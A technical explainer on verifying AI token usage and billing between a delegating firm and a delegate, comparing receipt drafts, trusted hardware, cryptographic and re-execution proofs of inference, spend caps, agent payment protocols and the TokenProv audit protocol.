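Zhang and colleagues define records for such disagreements. A correction must refer to the original record and state whether it replaces, amends, reverses or annotates that record. A dispute record should identify the contested records, the reason and the evidence. The draft sets no rules for arbitration or compensation, so the firms would have to agree on those in their own contract.

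But if only the document firm can see the provider's log, it can still sign a false count with little risk.

### Receipt drafts at the IETF

Several receipt formats are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors update it. The drafts by Nelson, xkumakichi, Stone, and Zhang and colleagues are individual proposals with no standing as standards, as are *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) and *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026). All six are intended for "informational" status, so they wouldn't become internet standards even if published.

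The word "receipt" means different things in these drafts. In Nelson's, before the agent starts, the user signs a list of permitted and forbidden actions, a time limit, and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. This receipt can settle whether the investment firm authorized a web search, but no required field records what the search consumed. Farley's receipts record whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool or resource. Gomes Marques links the fields of such receipts to legal and regulatory requirements, including two articles of the EU AI Act.

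| Draft | What it records or arranges | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson | What the user authorizes before the agent acts | 15 December 2026 |
| Farley | Decisions to allow or refuse access | 2 March 2027 |
| Gomes Marques | Access decisions, in a form suited to regulators | 4 March 2027 |
| xkumakichi | Whether a tool call succeeded and how long it took | 3 January 2027 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens and other resources used | 8 November 2026 |
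| Stone | Escrow and payment for delivered work | 25 September 2026 |

xkumakichi's format comes close to a usage receipt, since it identifies the caller, the agent, the input and the output, but it has no field for tokens. A developer might be tempted to add one. The signature covers only a fixed list of fields, so anyone could change the added count and the receipt would still pass the check. The draft tells software to treat any unknown field as unauthenticated.

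Only the draft by Zhang and colleagues focuses on consumption. Its example of a model call lists 1,832 input tokens, 412 output tokens and 960 reasoning tokens, as observed at a gateway. The accompanying profile labels all three counts "provider-reported", so a gateway that signed this record would be confirming that it received these numbers, not that the provider counted them correctly. The draft also allows the label "verified" but doesn't require any particular form of evidence for it.

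## Tying a receipt to the computation it describes

The token count on a signed receipt is true only if a model processed and generated that many tokens for that call. To establish this, someone who does not gain from a false count has to control the measurement or check the computation afterwards. Protected hardware can count the tokens or run the whole model. Without such hardware, a provider can supply a mathematical proof of the computation, or a second party can run the model again.

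### A token counter in protected hardware

The simplest arrangement puts only the counter in a TEE:

1. The provider loads a small counting program into the protected hardware and sends the client the attestation.
2. The client checks that the attestation matches the published code of the program.
3. After each call, the provider's model server passes the text to the program.
4. The program splits the text into tokens, counts them and signs the count with a key that stays inside the TEE.

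This adds little computation, because counting tokens takes far less than generating them. The client has to trust the hardware, the program and whoever supplies the text, and the supplier is the weak point.

Suppose the model writes 100 tokens of hidden reasoning while drafting the summary, and the provider adds 1,000 tokens of filler before passing the text to the program. The program counts 1,100 reasoning tokens and signs a total of 5,500 for the call instead of 4,500. The attestation is valid and the program has correctly counted what it received, but the total includes 1,000 tokens the model never generated. The client can recount the tokens in the visible draft, but it can't recount the reasoning tokens because the reasoning is hidden.

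The audited party supplies the evidence, as in the audits that Hoque and colleagues tested. Reading the reasoning might not expose the filler either. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a provider could have a cheaper model write reasoning that fits the answer.

A party that gains from a low count would instead leave tokens out. If the document firm ran an open model on its own machine, it could pass only 5,900 of its 8,200 tokens to the counter.

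### Running the whole model in protected hardware

When the model and the token counter run in the same protected environment, the provider cannot add filler before the count, because the attested program both generates the reasoning and counts its tokens.

Some companies already run models this way, mainly to keep prompts private. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes the usual set-up as a protected processor, such as one with Intel's TDX, combined with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode. The client checks the attestation, then sends an encrypted prompt, which a gateway can forward but not read. A program inside the protected machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model server on the GPU. Auditors can compare the attestation with fingerprints of the public source code, and they can use public logs to check later what ran on a given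 day.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice offer this kind of service, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one. Miller estimates that TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that the gateway OpenRouter processes each day.

For such a service to issue token receipts, the attested code would also have to count the tokens and sign the result. The attestation would need to cover the model's weights, or the provider could load a smaller model into the approved program. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ties the count to the execution either this way or with a proof the provider generates later.

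NVIDIA's protected mode slows models moderately. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a throughput loss on the H100 of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one, while Guo and colleagues cite a figure of about 20%. Replacing hardware could be a bigger obstacle, because providers that run models on Google's TPUs or Amazon's own chips can't use this mode. Guo and colleagues expect a large-scale switch to require an expensive redesign.

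### When the metered party owns the machine

Attested inference moves the client's trust from the provider to the hardware. According to Song, the client then relies on the chip maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The client also relies on whoever reviewed the attested code, since an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it counts correctly.

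Researchers have also published physical attacks on TEEs. These require physical access to the machine, so a customer who wants to keep prompts from outside hackers may reasonably consider them unlikely. Metering is different because the party with a reason to falsify the count may own the machine and be able to work on it undisturbed. If that party extracted a signing key, it could sign false counts that pass every check. The document firm would be in this position if it metered its own model on its own server.

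A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the protected machine to run in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in the count. The client would then have to trust that company to keep the document firm away from the hardware.

Recent events also give some reason to be cautious about companies that run TEEs. Miller reports that HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. After this revealed a breach or misuse, OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. The disconnection doesn't show how the secrets leaked or whether the protected hardware failed.

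### Proving the computation mathematically

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the provider from changing them later. After a call, the provider produces a proof that these weights turn the prompt into the output. The client can check the proof without the weights and with much less work than running the model. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client learns nothing else about the weights or the intermediate values.

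Most such systems turn the computation into equations between polynomials and check them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks a point at random from *N* possibilities, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. With *N* around 2¹²⁴, as in one recent system, that probability is negligible.

The method needs an exactly defined computation, and ordinary inference doesn't provide one. Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of the additions depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. These small differences can change which token the model picks, and one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. *MarginGate*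 (2026) found that changing only the batch size changed between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens, depending on the model and the task.

Several proof systems avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does so for open models of about 30 billion parameters. Its proof checks equations using remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, so a false equation could pass. With a prime of 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2 would pass because 9 and 2 leave the same remainder. *Sable* therefore limits the values in each equation so that both sides stay below the prime and equal remainders mean equal numbers.

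Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B. The proof cost 6.4 cents, which is more than the 5-cent budget for the whole contract in the running example. It covers every generated token, the random choices between tokens and the rule for when to stop, so it ties the length of the reply to the computation.

Sable proves that the model produced a given sequence of tokens, but whoever verifies a token receipt has to know that sequence, so a provider that hides its model's reasoning would have to show that reasoning to an auditor. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model.

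Anthropic published FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system, on 2 November 2026. The motive, according to its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that users can't currently tell whether a routing service or an attacker has substituted another model. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100, in windows of 1,024 tokens, but by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Even then, the proof doesn't show that the token count is complete, because a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply.

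The table compares these systems with Song's, which proves a random sample of the work. FlashProve-Next is by an independent researcher, despite its name.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| What a proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply | A random sample of the work |
| Arithmetic | Whole numbers | Whole numbers | Floating point |
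| Time compared with inference | 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times | About 103 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 134.8 MiB | 8 MiB |

The systems can't be ranked by these times because the baselines differ. Song compares FlashProve with the time a fast commercial-style server takes to read the same text, while Solberg compares Sable with Solberg's own whole-number server. Song's figure for FlashProve-Next uses a model that answers one request at a time.

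Progress has still been substantial. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which would come to about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. But a proof that takes 40 to 100 times the resources of the inference is still impractical for every call.

Whole-number models also behave differently from the originals. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit model in 86.3% of positions. The practical loss may be small, since whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A provider still has to serve the whole-number version for the proof to describe the answer the customer received. An honest provider that serves the original model may be unable to prove its answers.

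The start-up Attestable, which announced a proof system in August 2026, also converts matrix multiplications to whole numbers, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Attestable describes the conversion and a limit of 16,000 tokens as temporary.

### Proving a random sample of the work

Song's design leaves the provider's ordinary server unchanged. The provider commits in advance to its weights, hidden prompts and rules for choosing tokens. The server records intermediate values while the model runs. After the response, the provider commits to this record, and a random draw selects which parts it must prove. Each selected step starts from the server's recorded inputs, so small differences don't build up from one step to the next, and its result must match the record within a calculated rounding error.

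If a fraction σ of the work is bad, the chance of catching it with *k* samples is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

For σ = 0.5, a few samples would be enough if the provider had only one attempt, but a dishonest provider could prepare many versions in private and submit one that happened to pass. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With 105 samples, a bad record has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of passing on each attempt, so the chance that any attempt passes is about 2⁻⁴¹. The design draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in all. Lowering σ to 0.1 would take 2,073 samples in all and about 6.6 times as much work per proof.

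FlashProve-Next's proof covers the reported token counts and the hidden reasoning without revealing the reasoning, so it comes closest of the proof systems described here to what a token receipt needs. But at its default threshold, the check isn't guaranteed to catch a provider that skips almost half of the work, or replaces almost half of the generated tokens, in every response. Song chose the threshold to catch coarse cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model. On a token bill, the same threshold could let through a large amount of padding.

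The measured proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, used 153 samples and relied on an outside source for the random draw. It took about 570 seconds, while the inference took 5.5. Song therefore proposes proving at most 1% of responses. Tests on a 30-billion-parameter model covered parts of the system but didn't include a proof of a full response.

A much faster check gives a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals those along one path through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof, and verification took about 12 milliseconds. The proof was larger, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. Because the client sees only one path, a single check can miss a fault elsewhere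 in the computation.

### Running the model again

A second party that has the model can check an answer by repeating the computation on the answer's exact sequence of tokens and testing whether the model would have chosen each one. This differs from giving a delegate the same task twice and comparing the token counts, which vary widely between honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

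1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its settings and a random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices between tokens.
2. The provider generates an answer in the usual way.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer through its own copy of the model in one pass.
4. At each position, the verifier works out which token the agreed seed should have produced and scores the difference.

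A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the noise that the seed determines, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the provider reports token *t* and the verifier would have picked token *v*, the score for that position is

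δ = *z*ᵥ − *z*ₜ

The score is zero when the two tokens match, small when rounding differences change a close choice between tokens, and larger when the verifier's model rates another token clearly higher. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on different hardware, which show how much variation is normal.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on two 8-billion-parameter models and on Qwen3-30B-A3B. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 output tokens, the method could almost perfectly tell the advertised 16-bit model from a 4-bit version, which is cheaper to run. The 400-token summary would be long enough to reveal a change of that size. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and the smallest were hard to find in Qwen3-30B-A3B unless the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

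The provider does no extra work when generating the answer. The verifier runs one pass, often at three to five times the speed of the original generation because the model can process all the tokens together. Re-execution therefore takes far less computation than a full proof. For an open model, a client can test a provider without the provider's cooperation by setting the temperature to zero so that the seed no longer matters.

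The method can also test whether the model generated its hidden reasoning, if the verifier can read it. Filler would contain many tokens that the model wouldn't have chosen at that point. If the provider deleted a passage from the middle of the reasoning, the tokens after the cut would probably stop matching the model's choices too. But the verifier wouldn't detect a separate call that the provider or the document firm left out.

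A related method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), gives weaker evidence about token counts. The provider sends compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, and a verifier recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, run the model over it once and obtain perfect fingerprints. Padded reasoning could therefore pass, because the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

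To run any of these checks, a verifier needs the model's weights and the full text. The investment firm could run them if the document firm used an open model and handed over its prompts. For a closed model, the provider would have to give an auditor access to the weights and the hidden reasoning, and the client would have to trust the auditor.

### IMMACULATE: commitments on every request, audits on a few

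IMMACULATE, a framework by Guo and colleagues, lets an auditor check a closed model without seeing it. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model. For every request, the server records the logits behind each choice the model makes, or a shortened form of them, and returns a hash of this record with the answer and the token count. The record takes about 1 KB per token, and the provider can delete it after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

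The auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary customers, then reveals itself and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. The provider then runs the full-precision model on the same request, forcing it to make the same choices as the original run so that a small rounding difference can't lead it to a different answer. At each step, the verification program measures how far the recorded logits are from the full-precision ones. It also checks that the recorded choices produce the answer and token count that the provider reported.

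One of the distance measures compares the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible token:

distance = ½ · Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Large distances are rare in honest runs and more common in runs of cheaper versions of a model. The auditor flags a response if the share of its steps with a distance above one threshold exceeds a second threshold.

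Guo and colleagues tested four models on 1,500 questions. They treated 16-bit arithmetic as honest and looked for two kinds of cheating, switching to 8-bit arithmetic and using a smaller model. The first three numeric columns give the share of steps with a distance above 0.1. The last two give the throughput lost on ordinary requests and the verification time relative to inference time.

| Model | Honest | 8-bit | Smaller model | Throughput loss | Verification time |
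|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested | 0.9% | 900 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested | 1.0% | 800 times |

A single audit usually misses 8-bit arithmetic. It caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of such responses, depending on the model and the questions, and between 42% and 99% of responses from a smaller model. The framework makes up for this with numbers. If a provider cheats on a fraction α of requests and an audit catches a bad response with probability *r*, the number of audits needed to keep the chance of escape down to η is

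*N* = log η / log(1 − α*r*)

With α = 10%, *r* = 1% and η = 5%, this comes to about 3,000 audits. That is very few for a service that answers billions of requests, so slow verification adds almost no overhead overall. The number of audits also determines how well they deter cheating.

The calculation assumes that honest responses almost never fail. Guo and colleagues estimate a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, but they tested only thousands of responses and had to extrapolate from the most extreme ones.

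The paper describes IMMACULATE as needing no trusted hardware, which is true of the GPUs that serve customers, but the prototype runs the slow verification in a TEE on an ordinary processor with Intel's TDX. The times in the table are therefore for trusted hardware, and a zero-knowledge proof would take substantially longer. Because the model is secret, the provider would probably run this TEE itself, so physical attacks remain a concern.

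Guo and colleagues argue that a test for substituted models also covers inflated token counts, because a provider that overreports tokens is in effect running a different model, one with dummy steps added. They didn't test this separately. The argument is plausible for heavy padding, because the full-precision model would give quite different probabilities at the dummy steps. A provider that added only a few tokens might stay below the second threshold, and the experiments don't show how many it could add.

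A passed audit is also about the provider's general conduct. It doesn't show that the receipt for the quarterly report is correct, unless the investment firm or the document firm can request an audit of that call.

### Accurate counts and unnecessary work

A proof can confirm that the model generated every token of a discarded draft, but not that the draft was necessary for the summary. The designs state this limit differently. Song excludes cases in which the model itself shortens its reasoning, and Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that raise the provider's computing costs, so a provider that made its model reason for longer than necessary could pass the audit.

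Proofs of inference also don't check most of the contract's other constraints. For example, they show which model produced the tokens but not which company sent the request, so they don't show whether the document firm passed the task to a subcontractor.

Protected hardware can give partial assurance about data retention. If the attested code has no way to store prompts, a client has good reason to believe that the protected machine keeps no copy. A mathematical proof or a second run can't provide this assurance, because copying a prompt doesn't change the computation. But attested inference covers only what happens inside the protected machine. The document firm's agent receives the confidential notes before its first model call and could save a copy then.

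## Billing integration: replacing the delegate's report with the payer's record

A model provider must record token use to bill for it, and the account holder can read that record. In the running example, the document firm holds the account, so the investment firm sees only the figures the document firm passes on. Billing integration, which Prakash names as a remedy but does not describe, changes who holds the account or what payment depends on.

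The two firms could do this in several ways. The investment firm could give the document firm's agent a key to its own provider account. A platform could meter the calls and bill both firms. Or the document firm could charge a fixed price and pay for its own tokens. None of these charges depends on the document firm's own token count, but each arrangement still lets someone misreport something.

| Arrangement | Who pays the provider | What sets the charge | Who can still misreport |
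|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the delegator's account | The investment firm | The provider's usage record | The provider, about the count; the document firm, about what it used the key for |
| Platform billing | The platform | The platform's records | The platform, to either firm; the provider, to the platform |
| Fixed price | The document firm | The agreed price | The document firm, about the work it did |

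### A key on the delegator's account

An API key is a secret string the provider uses to identify which account to charge for a call. Suppose the investment firm creates a new key for the summary task and gives it to the document firm's agent. Every call the agent makes with that key appears in the investment firm's usage record. The agent could still use 8,200 tokens and report 5,900, but the investment firm would have no reason to read the report. The provider also returns its usage figure to the agent with each response, so both firms can see it and base a payment on it.

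The provider can still overstate the token count. This matters for the token budget but less for the dollar budget, because the investment firm pays whatever the provider charges, even if the count is wrong.

The document firm can't change the record, but it could use the key for another client's work. The record would show how many tokens the key used, not what they were for. The investment firm can limit this by issuing a separate key for each task and cancelling it when the summary arrives. As with a gateway, the record leaves out calls the agent makes through another account.

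Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* provides most of what this arrangement needs. An organisation's administrators can filter token use by key and view it in intervals as short as a minute, and the figures typically appear within five minutes of a call. Dollar figures come only as daily totals, which administrators can group by workspace (a subdivision of the organisation's account) or by type of charge, but not by key. To check the $0.05 limit on a single task, the investment firm would have to multiply the token counts by the published prices. This calculation could miss some costs, because the token record leaves out code that an agent runs on Anthropic's servers.

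### Monthly caps and a five-cent task

A usage record shows an overrun only after it has happened, so the investment firm needs a cap on the key or the account to stop one. Providers use the word "limit" for two different controls. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while calls continue, from a hard limit, which makes further calls fail with an error. Customers can set a monthly hard limit for the whole organisation or for one project.

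Google lets customers cap spending on a project in AI Studio, its website for developers, or on one service within a project through Google Cloud. According to Google's *Billing* guide for the Gemini API, keys have no billing settings of their own, and all the keys in a project count towards the same cap. To cap one delegate, the investment firm would therefore have to give it a separate project.

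| Where the customer sets the cap | Smallest unit | How spending can pass the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A project | Some calls get through before the limit takes effect |
| Google AI Studio | A project | Billing data can arrive about ten minutes late; batch jobs and agent sessions can run over |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | Enforcement lags, and calls already running finish |

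If spending exceeds a Google Cloud cap, the customer pays for the excess, so *Manage spend cap budgets* recommends setting the cap slightly below the real limit. Google enforces its caps on estimated costs because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. The estimates use list prices and ignore discounts, so a customer with a 20% discount would reach a $100 cap after spending $80.

These caps are too slow and too coarse for the example contract. The summary takes a few model calls, which could all finish before the billing data for the first one arrives. A monthly cap of $5 would cover 100 tasks at $0.05 each, but one runaway task could use the whole amount and block the other 99.

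The caps do work against long loops. The two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill in eleven days spent about $30 every ten minutes on average. At that rate, a cap with a ten-minute delay would have overshot its limit by roughly $30.

Prepaid credit also limits losses, but it can stop unrelated work. When a Gemini API balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working. A delegate that used up the credit would halt the investment firm's other agents too. Processing delays can push the balance below zero, and Google then deducts the shortfall from the next purchase.

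Some smaller providers offer finer control. Speechify's *spend limits* describes separate limits for a key, a project and a workspace, and a key stops working at its own limit even if the workspace has money left. With a large provider, the investment firm could get a similar result by keeping the real key and issuing virtual ones through a gateway. *Token Budgets* gives LiteLLM as an example of a gateway that enforces a budget for each virtual key on every request.

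Another option is the output limit that providers such as OpenAI apply to a single call. *Token Budgets* rates this limit as stronger than any cap in the client's own software, because that software can't bypass it. But the limit is set in the request, so the document firm's agent would choose it, and the limit doesn't restrict the number of calls.

The investment firm should test a cap with a small amount before relying on it. In *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI developer forum thread that predates the current hard limits, a user reported that OpenAI support had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. The documentation at the time described them as hard limits.

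### A fixed price

If the document firm charges $0.05 for the summary and pays the provider itself, it bears the cost of any overrun. At the contract's average price, the firm would lose 1.8 cents on the task if it used 8,200 tokens.

A firm that does many similar tasks can absorb such losses by charging slightly more than the typical task costs. If costs are log-normally distributed with a geometric standard deviation *s*, then

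mean cost ÷ median cost = exp((ln *s*)² / 2)

Smékal measured a spread of *s* = 1.34 when one model repeated the same coding task. At that spread, the mean cost is about 4% above the median, so the document firm could break even by charging that much more than its median cost. If the tasks varied more, with *s* = 2, the difference would be about 27%. A fixed price therefore requires a larger markup for work that neither firm can predict than for routine work.

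Agents can already buy and sell on these terms using x402, a payment protocol named after the web's "Payment Required" status code. A server answers a request with its price, and the client resends the request with a signed payment. x402's *Payment Schemes* defines an `exact` scheme for fixed prices, in which the buyer authorizes only the advertised amount.

Fixed prices can also pass down a chain of delegates. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) cites EpochX, which treats tasks as bounties. EpochX locks money for a task and settles the payment later, and an agent can divide its budget among further delegates. According to the paper, EpochX's published model and tests don't establish what happens if a message arrives twice or a settlement arrives late. Either fault could lead to a wrong payment even when nobody disputes the price.

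The document firm has no reason to lie about tokens while the price is fixed, but it may have one when the firms negotiate the next price. It could then claim that a typical summary uses 8,200 tokens when it uses 5,000. The investment firm can compare the quote with other delegates' quotes, which is easier than checking the claim. It still has to check the quality of the summary.

### Authorizing a maximum and paying for actual use

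Agent payment protocols also offer a compromise between a fixed price and an open-ended bill. The buyer authorizes a maximum, and the seller charges for actual use up to that amount. The x402 version is the `upto` scheme, and ForkLog reports that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched it on 9 April 2026.

Polygon's *per inference billing* includes an example that matches the contract's cost budget. A seller offers a model call with up to 4,096 output tokens for at most $0.05. The buyer signs for that maximum, and the seller runs the model, calculates the cost from its own measurements and submits it for settlement. In a similar example from Base, the buyer authorizes $0.10 and pays $0.04.

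The buyer's signature prevents a charge above the maximum, but the seller decides what to charge within that limit. If the document firm used $0.03 worth of tokens, it could charge $0.05 and the payment would still be valid. The protocol therefore enforces the cost budget but doesn't show whether the charge is correct. Base also advises sellers to decide in advance what to charge for failures, timeouts and partial work, which LDP's contract doesn't specify.

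Settling every small payment separately on a blockchain would be slow and expensive, so some schemes combine them. The buyer makes one deposit and then signs a voucher for each request. In x402's version, each voucher is for the total the seller may claim so far. If the investment firm signs vouchers for 2 cents, 3.5 cents and 5 cents, the document firm can claim 5 cents in total, not 10.5. The document firm therefore gains nothing by submitting an old voucher again.

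The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) uses similar vouchers for payments per request, per token or per byte. A buyer that pays in small steps can stop signing vouchers when something looks wrong, which limits its loss to roughly one step.

Tempo's *mpp sessions* compares such a session to paying at a petrol pump, which places a hold on the customer's card and charges the final amount afterwards. In many countries public inspectors test petrol pumps, but the seller's own software counts the tokens in a session.

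The protocols can also fail to keep payments within the buyer's authorization, which is their main purpose. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, MPP and two protocols for purchases by agents, AP2 and ACP. AP2 records the user's limits in signed mandates. ACP issues payment tokens that restrict the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry date.

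The researchers modelled all four in Tamarin, a program that either proves that a protocol obeys a rule or finds a sequence of steps that breaks it. Of the 86 cases they checked, 46 reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and the other 40 were inconsistencies that nobody had documented. One property they examined is that reservations, usage, fees and debits stay within the authorized budget, even when several payments run at once.

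In one case, the seller was at risk. x402's rules for the Cardano blockchain recommend, but don't require, that a seller wait for a payment to be confirmed. A seller can deliver while the payment is still in the queue of unconfirmed transactions, and the network may then reverse the payment. Jiang and colleagues proved that this can't happen in their model if sellers refuse unconfirmed payments. Most of their results concern specifications, so a particular seller's software may already include a check that the specification lacks. They also confirmed ten findings with working attacks or other executable tests.

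### TokenProv: checking a platform's bill

A platform that routes every call can count the tokens, charge the investment firm and pay the provider and the document firm. Both firms then rely on the platform's figures instead of each other's. If the platform takes a percentage of each charge, it gains by overstating use. It could also tell the investment firm that the task used 8,200 tokens and tell the document firm 5,900. The firms could discover that mismatch by comparing statements, but they would not discover a false figure that the platform gave to both. A platform's records can also agree with each other while the count remains in doubt, as with the gateway that billed exactly for the surplus it reported.

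TokenProv, the protocol that Du and colleagues propose, lets an auditor check such a bill against records that several parties signed during the work. It involves a user, the software that runs the agent, a gateway and a provider. In the running example, the investment firm is the user and the document firm runs the agent software. The protocol has six steps:

1. The investment firm signs an authorization. It lists the permitted providers, models and pricing rules, and sets limits on tokens, calls, retries and spending.
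2. The agent software gives each call its own identifier and signs a record when the call starts. A retry gets a new identifier and a link to the failed call.
3. The agent software and the gateway both sign a handoff record for the call. The gateway and the provider then sign another, which includes a hash of the earlier handoff and fixes the model and the price list before the model runs.
4. The provider runs the model and signs a receipt with the token counts, the charge and a commitment to the result.
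5. When all the calls have ended, the gateway and the agent software sign a settlement, and a shared ledger stores it. The ledger rejects a second initial settlement under the same authorization.
6. An auditor checks a random sample of settlements, along with any that the investment firm challenges.

Both parties to a handoff keep a copy, and either can send it directly to the auditor. The gateway that prepares the bill therefore doesn't control all the evidence about it.

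The auditor uses the handoffs to establish which calls the provider accepted, then counts the receipts for each call in the settlement. If *N*(*c*) is the number of receipts for call *c*, the audit requires

*N*(*c*) = 1 if the provider accepted call *c*, and *N*(*c*) = 0 otherwise

This rule includes calls that failed after the provider accepted them, although the investment firm's authorization may make such calls free. The auditor then recomputes the bill:

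correct bill = sum of charges for billable calls + permitted fees

The result must equal both the settled amount and the bill the investment firm received, and it must be within the signed budget. Because the audit happens after settlement, it detects an overrun but doesn't prevent it.

### Two calls and a duplicated receipt

Du and colleagues describe a user who authorizes two model calls, one to draft a summary and one to check it. Suppose the draft uses 2,900 tokens and the check uses 1,900. At the contract's average price, the two calls cost 4 cents. The gateway duplicates the receipt for the draft, omits the receipt for the check, and bills for 5,800 tokens, or 4.8 cents.

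The bill looks correct. It has two receipts for two authorized calls, the provider's signature on each is genuine, and the charges add up to the total. Both the tokens and the cost are within the contract's budgets. A client that checked each receipt separately would pay 21% too much. The one-to-one match exposes both changes:

| Call | Tokens | Handoff signed by gateway and provider | Receipts required | Receipts in the bill |
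|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2,900 | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Check | 1,900 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

A list of accepted receipts would be enough to catch the copied receipt. The handoff reveals the omitted call, and would do so even if the gateway had copied nothing. If the gateway withholds its copy of the handoff, the provider can submit its own, and has a reason to if it won't be paid for the omitted call.

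### Proofs of the accounting

Receipts can match and still contain false token counts, so TokenProv's design also requires the provider to tie each count to the model's execution, using either protected hardware or a mathematical proof.

The proofs that Du and colleagues benchmarked cover only the accounting. They check a commitment to the accounting data, the calculation of the charge from the token counts, and a match between request hashes. They don't check that the model generated the tokens, so a provider that put a false count into its accounting data could still produce a valid proof of this kind. The hardware test measured only the time to sign a receipt with a protected key, while the accounting ran on an ordinary machine.

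TokenProv lets the provider postpone the proofs. The provider puts a commitment to the necessary data in each receipt, so it can't change the data after learning which requests the auditor has chosen. For a request with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the protocol's processing time before the audit from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The total processing time stayed about the same, at 1.32 seconds with immediate proofs and 1.34 seconds with postponed ones.

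The time saved comes from requests that nobody audits. When the auditor checked 10% of requests, proving and checking took an average of 124 milliseconds per request, compared with about 1.25 seconds when the auditor checked them all. But the provider has to store the data for every request until the agreed audit period ends.

Postponing proofs would matter much more for inference than for accounting. An accounting proof took about 0.15 seconds per call, while Sable's proof of a long reply from a much larger model took about 600 times as long.

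### What the tests measured

Du and colleagues ran TokenProv with five open models of 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each request involved eight sequential model calls. These runs used signed provider receipts without the accounting proofs, and the auditor checked every request.

TokenProv's throughput was 94.4% to 107.4% of an unprotected system's, depending on the model. TokenProv can't make a model faster, so the figures above 100% reflect noise from the shared GPUs. In one round with one model, TokenProv's response time was 43% longer than the unprotected system's, although the average difference for that model was about 9%. The time spent outside the model is a better measure of the protocol's overhead, and it averaged 54 to 66 milliseconds per request while the request was running. For the smallest model, whose requests took about 19 seconds, that was roughly 0.3% of the request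 time.

Storage may be a bigger overhead for small tasks. The evidence for one request took about 140 KiB, far more than the text of a 300-word summary. The timings exclude network delays between companies because all the parties' software ran on one server with a local ledger.

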